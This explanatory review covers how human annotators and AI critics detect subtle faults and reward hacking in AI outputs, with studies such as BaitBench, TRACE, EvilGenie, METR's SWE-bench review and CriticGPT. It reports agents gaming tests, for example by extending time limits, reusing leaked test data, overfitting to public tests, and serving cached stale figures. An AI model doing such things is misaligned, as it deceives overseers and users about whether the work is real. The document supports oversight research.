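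The comparison with hurried people is reasonable up to a point, since the study's own readers had time for less than a fifth of a passage. But they could search the passage for whatever the argument mentioned, which a reward model that never sees the passage can't do, and before RLHF they rejected more than half of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues say that the judges in earlier research also had other information to go on, and that the paper never mentions the shortened texts. A developer who noticed such a problem would normally fix it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

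Chandna and colleagues did not challenge the human verdicts or repeat that part of the study, and the flaws they found in the RLHF can't have affected outputs the model produced before that training. The model had not yet been rewarded for pleasing a judge, but people with relevant experience, decent pay and a few minutes to judge still accepted 41–47% of its wrong answers and about 30% of its wrong programs.

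Even the 30% figure somewhat overstates how well the students did. Chandna and colleagues tested the starting model for the programming task and found that about 35% of its programs were correct. Rejecting every program unread would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 31.3% for students who spent nine minutes on each.

The figures from after RLHF also reflect what people actually did, and they show how reviewers handle outputs that training has made plausible but not true. How often ordinary training produces such outputs is disputed.

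These miss rates may not carry over to everyday annotation. Wen and colleagues showed people roughly equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, and the low-prevalence effect suggests people would miss a larger share of the wrong ones if they were rare. But the reading task used the most tempting wrong answer available, which probably raised the miss rate. Also, a wrong answer about a story is a plain mistake, whereas the stale sales report meets the manager's literal request.

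### Maintainers who turn down code that passes

People who know the material well can do much better than the tests. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review agents' fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Every fix they saw had already passed the benchmark's automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

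Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, all widely used by Python programmers, reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the fixes, depending on which model wrote them.

An annotator who accepted any fix that passed the tests would have approved all of these fixes and, by the maintainers' standard, been wrong about half the time. The students in Wen and colleagues' study worked in much the same way, although they wrote the tests themselves. A maintainer of the sales report would probably ask what refreshes the saved file, because they have dealt with stale data before and expect to get the complaints.

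This is good evidence that a person can notice what tests miss, but many of the problems people notice are much less serious than code that defeats the purpose of the task. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, reviewers marked agents' code for missing or incorrect core functions, but also for thin testing, poor documentation and untidy formatting. On 18 tasks from two large projects, the code often worked but was hard to use as it stood because of weak tests, formatting or general quality. A maintainer who rejects a fix for lacking documentation has not necessarily found that it defeats the purpose of the task.

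METR also points out that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. A rejection may mean only that the code needed another round of revision.

The study doesn't give a miss rate because it uses the maintainers' verdicts as the standard. If a maintainer approved a fix with a hidden fault, it counts as a good fix. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests, and it explains that it did so partly because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI's audit, published a few weeks earlier, makes that assumption look less safe. The assumption affects only estimates that include the failed fixes, not the finding about fixes that passed.

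### Reviewers who know what they are looking for

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a test of how well AI models detect reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic records of a coding agent at work, some showing honest work and others containing one or more of 54 kinds of reward hacking. In one record, the agent extends a time limit so that slow code passes, instead of making the code faster. The engineers who helped build TRACE looked specifically for perverse solutions like this.

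Three software engineers, each paid $20 an hour, read the records independently. They agreed well on whether a record contained reward hacking (kappa 0.776) and on which kind it was (kappa 0.82). If about half of the records contained reward hacking, two engineers gave the same answer on the first question about 89% of the time. If their errors were also independent, each was right about 94% of the time, far more often than the readers and students were.

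However, the remaining 6% doesn't measure how often annotators would miss reward hacking in ordinary work, because the engineers knew they were looking for it and had a list of its kinds to check against. In the final set, 268 of the 517 records contained reward hacking, so the engineers could expect to find it in about half of them. An annotator asked whether the sales report is good might never check, as one with the list would, whether the agent had met the target without doing the work.

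The engineers also seem to have had more time than most annotators. They rated the difficulty of detection 2.5 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant a few minutes and 3 meant about 15 minutes.

Deshpande and colleagues also selected records that people could solve. They asked Claude for hacks that were hard but possible to detect, and used an automatic check of detectability to help choose which records the engineers saw. The engineers accepted about 81% of those, and the researchers dropped the rest. Some of the rejected records were probably unrealistic, but others may have contained hacks that the engineers couldn't see, and dropping those would make the remaining set easier. The engineers' own labels were the only answer key, so their agreement provides little information about faults that all three overlooked.

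In some of the records, the user doesn't notice the trick and accepts the result. Deshpande and colleagues found that AI models often took this acceptance as a sign that nothing was wrong. They don't report whether the engineers ever did the same, but an annotator in a hurry could easily make that mistake. For example, if the manager thanks the agent for such a fast report, the conversation looks like a success.

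Other studies use people mainly to check outputs that have already been flagged. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems along with test files they could easily exploit. The researchers reviewed 27 problems by hand, nearly all because a model judge or an automatic check had flagged the agent's solution, and only spot-checked the rest. They think it unlikely that many bad solutions escaped every check, which is plausible, but these results can't be used to estimate how many faults a person would miss in a set of solutions that hadn't been selected this way.

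EvilGenie also shows that it can be hard to say what counts as a fault. Claude Code used what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution about 30 times on the 145 problems with clear rules. Such a program might work on small inputs but always return zero on large ones, because zero is usually right. Three of these solutions passed every test, including tests the agent had never seen. Gabor and colleagues class heuristics as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, since they could be an honest best effort. An annotator who recognised one might still approve it.

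### Faults that the finished code doesn't contain

What people notice also depends on where the evidence is. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents small data-analysis tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on new data. In one task, the same customers or devices could appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a customer's past results instead of learning to predict them. Two model judges classed, on average, 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

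Prasad and colleagues then checked which evidence the judges had cited in 409 runs. Both judges considered these runs reward hacking, and at least one said the trick was visible in the submitted code. The judges cited a median of 8.7% of the lines, or about nine lines in a 100-line program. Someone who reads the whole program will see those lines, but they may look no more important than the rest.

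In another task, the finished code showed no sign of the trick. The agents had to predict labels that the researchers had generated by tossing a virtual coin, so no honest method could beat 50% except by luck. But an agent can try many methods and keep the one that scores best. In the smallest version, the public test had only 20 rows. An agent that tries 50 random rules on it has about a 65% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right, and can then submit a tidy program that scores at least 75%.

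Both judges detected reward hacking in 41 runs of this task, and in all 41 they needed the record of the agent's actions. The steps they cited typically covered about half of the record. An annotator who reads only the program could understand every line and still have no reason to object, because the fault lies in how the agent chose the program. Reading the record helps only if the annotator connects many steps that each look harmless. The judges also had scores on new data, which annotators seldom get.

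Prasad and colleagues say that these figures do not measure how likely a person is to detect the problem. The lines a model cites may not be the ones that would alert a person, and a person might need fewer or more of them. The researchers also collected 31 human labels, deliberately concentrating on hard cases. In the 25 cases where the person and both judges gave a definite answer, each judge matched the person 19 times. Where a judge and the person differed, either could have been wrong.

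Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs across the three tasks. In 404 of these runs (59.3%), the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned the method, but in 291 of those 404, the agent described the shortcut as a successful technique. An annotator who reads such a summary learns about the shortcut but still has to recognize why it matters. Similarly, the agent that froze the sales figures might truthfully report that it had stored the totals to make the page load faster.

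In half of the runs, the agents also had an instruction not to rely on shortcuts of this kind. The instruction lowered the rate of reward hacking by only about six percentage points. Prasad and colleagues also compared 238 pairs of runs in which the agent used the shortcut both with and without the instruction. The share of agents that openly questioned their own method was 9.7% without the instruction and 26.5% with it, so even when the instruction didn't prevent the shortcut, it often made the fault easier for a reader to notice.

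### The missing measurement

None of these studies tested working annotators on subtle perverse solutions at their normal pace, without telling them what to look for. Wen and colleagues came closest on time and pay, but many of their wrong outputs were plain mistakes. They also note that most studies of reviewers with AI assistance have not tested people on subtle, misleading errors.

An annotation company could run the missing study with tools it already has. It would mix outputs like the stale sales report into the ordinary queue, as it does with gold questions, and leave the timer, pay and instructions unchanged. Measuring a miss rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 verdicts on faulty outputs. If 2% of the queue is faulty, annotators must complete about 4,600 tasks to produce those verdicts. At 60 tasks a day each, that would take one person 77 days, or 20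 people less than a week.

Making the faulty outputs would be the harder part. A fault invented for a study may be easier to notice than one a model learns in training, because training can reinforce faults that people have overlooked before. The queue would also need sound outputs that resemble the faulty ones. For the sales report, this could be a version that reads from a saved file but refreshes the file after every sale. Without it, an annotator could get a perfect score by rejecting every report that uses a saved file, without checking whether the figures were current.

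## What helps reviewers notice more

Annotators can miss a fault because they lack time, knowledge or any reason to suspect it, and a remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others. Most of the remedies that researchers have tested give annotators an AI assistant, because a model can process text quickly and provide some information on most subjects. However, annotators may adopt the assistant's mistakes, as they did in several experiments.

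### Written critiques from a model

A critique points out a specific problem in an output. It mainly saves time, because the annotator only has to confirm the problem. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to list every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, with a flaw the writer had tried to hide. Some annotators also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model.

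Annotators working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those shown a model's critiques found it 45% of the time. Nobody had a time limit, and the assisted annotators took only slightly longer. About the same share of their comments was valid (71%, against 73% without help), but they wrote more comments, so by these figures the number of invalid comments rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The model's critiques improved detection even though they were helpful less often than critiques written by people.

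*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger assistant on code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that annotators would rate highly. Annotators inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and had instructions to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT still caught many more of them than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries.

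The researchers also compared reviews of programs with naturally occurring bugs, which annotators had already caught in ordinary work.

| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | How often annotators preferred the review to a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

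Annotators working with CriticGPT contributed little to finding bugs and mainly removed false alarms. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

One of the bugs resembles a subtle perverse solution. A user asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir-old" would also pass. CriticGPT flagged this, though it exaggerated other problems in the same program.

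McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the output with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critiques look somewhat more effective than they were, because the 24% covers only outputs that the critic had flagged.

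Critiques didn't significantly help with hard competition problems. Annotators had 20 minutes to choose between a working program and a faulty one, without running either. The critic couldn't find the bugs in these programs, so its critiques contained nothing useful to the annotators.

### Newer critics

Current critics can examine more than the text the annotator sees. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding system, Codex. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole project and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

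They deliberately tuned the deployed reviewer to miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is often wrong. In their formula, a comment is worth showing when:

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 10% chance of being right, takes five minutes to check, and wastes another ten minutes if it is wrong. Showing it takes up 14 minutes of the reviewer's time on average. If catching the fault would save ten hours later, the comment saves 60 minutes on average and is worth showing. If catching the fault would save only half an hour, the comment saves three minutes on average and isn't worth showing.

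Programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments are useful, but the figure leaves out the faults the reviewer missed, so it isn't a detection rate. The model underlying the reviewer also writes Codex's code, so it could miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

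Checking a critique can be difficult. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the models had read the analysis code. One said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that could undermine the paper's core data. Another said a criticism seemed correct, but they hadn't read all the code and couldn't rule out that the missing check was elsewhere. A third used another AI tool, Claude Code, to confirm a finding.

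A ready-made review can also narrow what people look at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, in some cases starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who had one kept 89% of the issues it listed and mostly looked at the places it mentioned. They did not find a larger number of serious faults than developers who started without one.

### Suggested labels

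Annotators can be shown a suggested label, which they then accept or change. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested such suggestions with 410 online annotators. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 quotes from community discussions about Covid-19 and marked which of 20 themes applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions either as text or already highlighted on the form.

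| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that most annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| GPT-4's score when graded against the annotators (1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

(The last two rows compare no suggestions with suggestions shown as text.)

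The suggestions didn't save time, though the assisted annotators also had to answer an extra question about each set of suggestions. They felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They failed hidden comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted annotators, so they hadn't simply stopped reading.

These themes are open to interpretation, and some suggestions may have reminded annotators of a theme they would have agreed with anyway. But a plausible suggestion can also replace the annotators' judgment, because they can accept it after deciding only that it isn't absurd, but need an opinion of their own to reject it. Annotators who see the same suggestion are also no longer independent. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the form highlighted the labels in advance. A developer who used these annotations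 to evaluate GPT-4 might mistake the extra agreement for reliability, and would partly be grading GPT-4 against itself.

Newer models have the same effect on questions with right answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 annotators judged 3,957 items, including factual claims, possible deception by a model, and plans for an agent's actions. Some saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. The researchers took the most common answer among three annotators. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

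The miss rate for unsafe plans rose from 10.3% to 18.8%, while annotators became better at recognising safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. Offering alternatives didn't help much either. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, annotators who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

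### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant can find relevant evidence and leave the verdict to the annotator. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several forms of help for online annotators who checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. On 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure, unaided annotators were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. On sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, annotators who saw this evidence did no worse than unaided ones.

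Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% where the fact-checker was right but lowered it where it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. Search results without selected quotations didn't help.

The benefit disappeared as annotators gained experience. On the full set of sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, seeing the evidence made no significant difference on the harder sentences, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made annotators less accurate. Practice may therefore have improved accuracy more than the assistant did, and a company that adopts an assistant needs to keep testing whether it helps.

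*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) also supports holding back the verdict. People used AI help to decide which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some got evaluative assistance, which generally means setting out evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, their odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high as with conventional explanations, with a margin of error from 4 to 28. If 30% of people had been right with conventional explanations, that would mean about 82% with evaluative assistance. People were also more likely to overcome an AI error that was plainly off the subject than a near miss, which is closer to a subtle perverse solution.

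Jain and colleagues also used the fact-checker to decide which sentences needed a person. When they accepted its high-confidence verdicts and sent the rest to annotators with evidence, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But Shi and colleagues tried many such rules on their safety tasks, and the best rule for each setup averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model. Such rules also depend on the model having low confidence when it is wrong, because no annotator will see a subtle perverse solution that the model approves with high confidence.

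### Changing the task

Splitting a long output into parts leaves an annotator less to keep in mind. In another condition of Shi and colleagues' study, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the annotator. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and the miss rate on unsafe plans rose from 10.3% to 15.1%.

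The problem may come more from the pre-filled answers than from the splitting. In one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so annotators mostly reviewed its answers. The study doesn't show what would happen if annotators had to answer every part themselves, which would take longer but keep their judgment independent.

Requiring annotators to give reasons or mark passages makes it harder to submit a verdict without examining the output. Marking passages added only 36 seconds per comparison in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, but that figure doesn't show whether annotators noticed more. The wording of the form probably matters a great deal, because an annotator can answer "Why is this good?" with "It is fast and the tests pass" without checking anything new.

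Seeing the record of an agent's actions helps annotators notice faults that don't appear in the result, such as the lucky guesses in *BaitBench*. Reading the record takes a long time, so a developer might show annotators the result first and the record only for outputs where the method matters.

Letting annotators answer "I cannot judge this" addresses the expertise gap, but they may rarely use it. McAleese and colleagues let annotators decline programs, and they declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. Some of those who went ahead clearly lacked the knowledge they needed. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess", but asked people to avoid it and counted it as an error. A fair test of this option would pay annotators the same for declining and send the task to someone qualified, because otherwise it only discourages guessing among people who know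 they are guessing.

### Planted faults

Because real threats are rare, airport security uses software that adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes this technique. It shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. It also lets the airport measure how many false threats they miss, because the airport knows which X-rays contain one.

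Keeping threats frequent counters the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies in which people also looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of frequent targets with full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again.

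Planted faults could do the same for annotators. The table uses the signal-detection formula from the section on fatigue, with *d′* = 2, and assumes that annotators adjust their threshold to the share of faulty outputs they see. The queue has 1,000 real outputs, 20 of them faulty.

| Faulty share after planting | Planted outputs needed | Real faults caught, of 20 | Good outputs rejected, of 980 |
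|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (none planted) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 89 | 9 | 18 |
| 20% | 225 | 12 | 44 |
| 50% | 960 | 17 | 155 |

Raising the share to 10% nearly triples the number of real faults caught and adds about 9% to the work. It would help much less with faults that hardly look suspicious (*d′* = 0.5), of which annotators would still catch only about 5%. For these, explaining the fault after a miss may matter more than the share, because it can teach annotators what to look for.

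McAleese and colleagues' method for inserting bugs would work well here. Someone adds a subtle fault to a good output and writes an explanation of it. The company then shows that explanation to any annotator who approves the output. Most gold questions are easy, but planted faults have to be hard to spot. They also have to vary, since Becker and colleagues found that planted targets mainly help people notice targets of the same kind. The company needs to remove the planted outputs from the training data afterwards, and it shouldn't fire annotators for missing a few.

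In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In the signal-detection model, this corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.1 and a strict threshold for objecting. With a neutral threshold, the same experts would have caught about 71% of the errors but wrongly objected to 29% of the correct ratings. They also seldom acted on what they noticed, changing their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing an error and 17% of the time after seeing a correct rating.

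### What would expose the stale sales report

The stale report looks right on the page, so a remedy has to make someone ask how the figures get updated.

| Remedy | Would it expose the stale figures? |
|---|---|
| Critique from a model that can open the whole project | Probably, since it can search for anything that refreshes the saved file |
| Critique from a model that sees only the page | No |
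| Suggested label | Only if the model noticed the fault, and a wrong suggestion would make approval more likely |
| Splitting the task | Only if one part asks what happens after a new sale |
| Required reasons | Only if the form asks where the figures come from |
| Record of the agent's actions | Yes, if the annotator understands the step that saves the figures |
| "I cannot judge this" | No, because the report looks easy to judge |
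| Planted faults | Probably, if the annotator has recently missed one that involved old data |

Adding "How does the report get new sales?" to the form would be the simplest fix, but somebody has to think of the question first, and it wouldn't help with the next unusual fault. A critique from a model with access to the project doesn't require anyone to anticipate the problem. Access also helps the model avoid a false alarm, because the code that refreshes the file may be in a part of the project the agent didn't change. The annotator can check a claim that nothing refreshes the file by entering a test sale.
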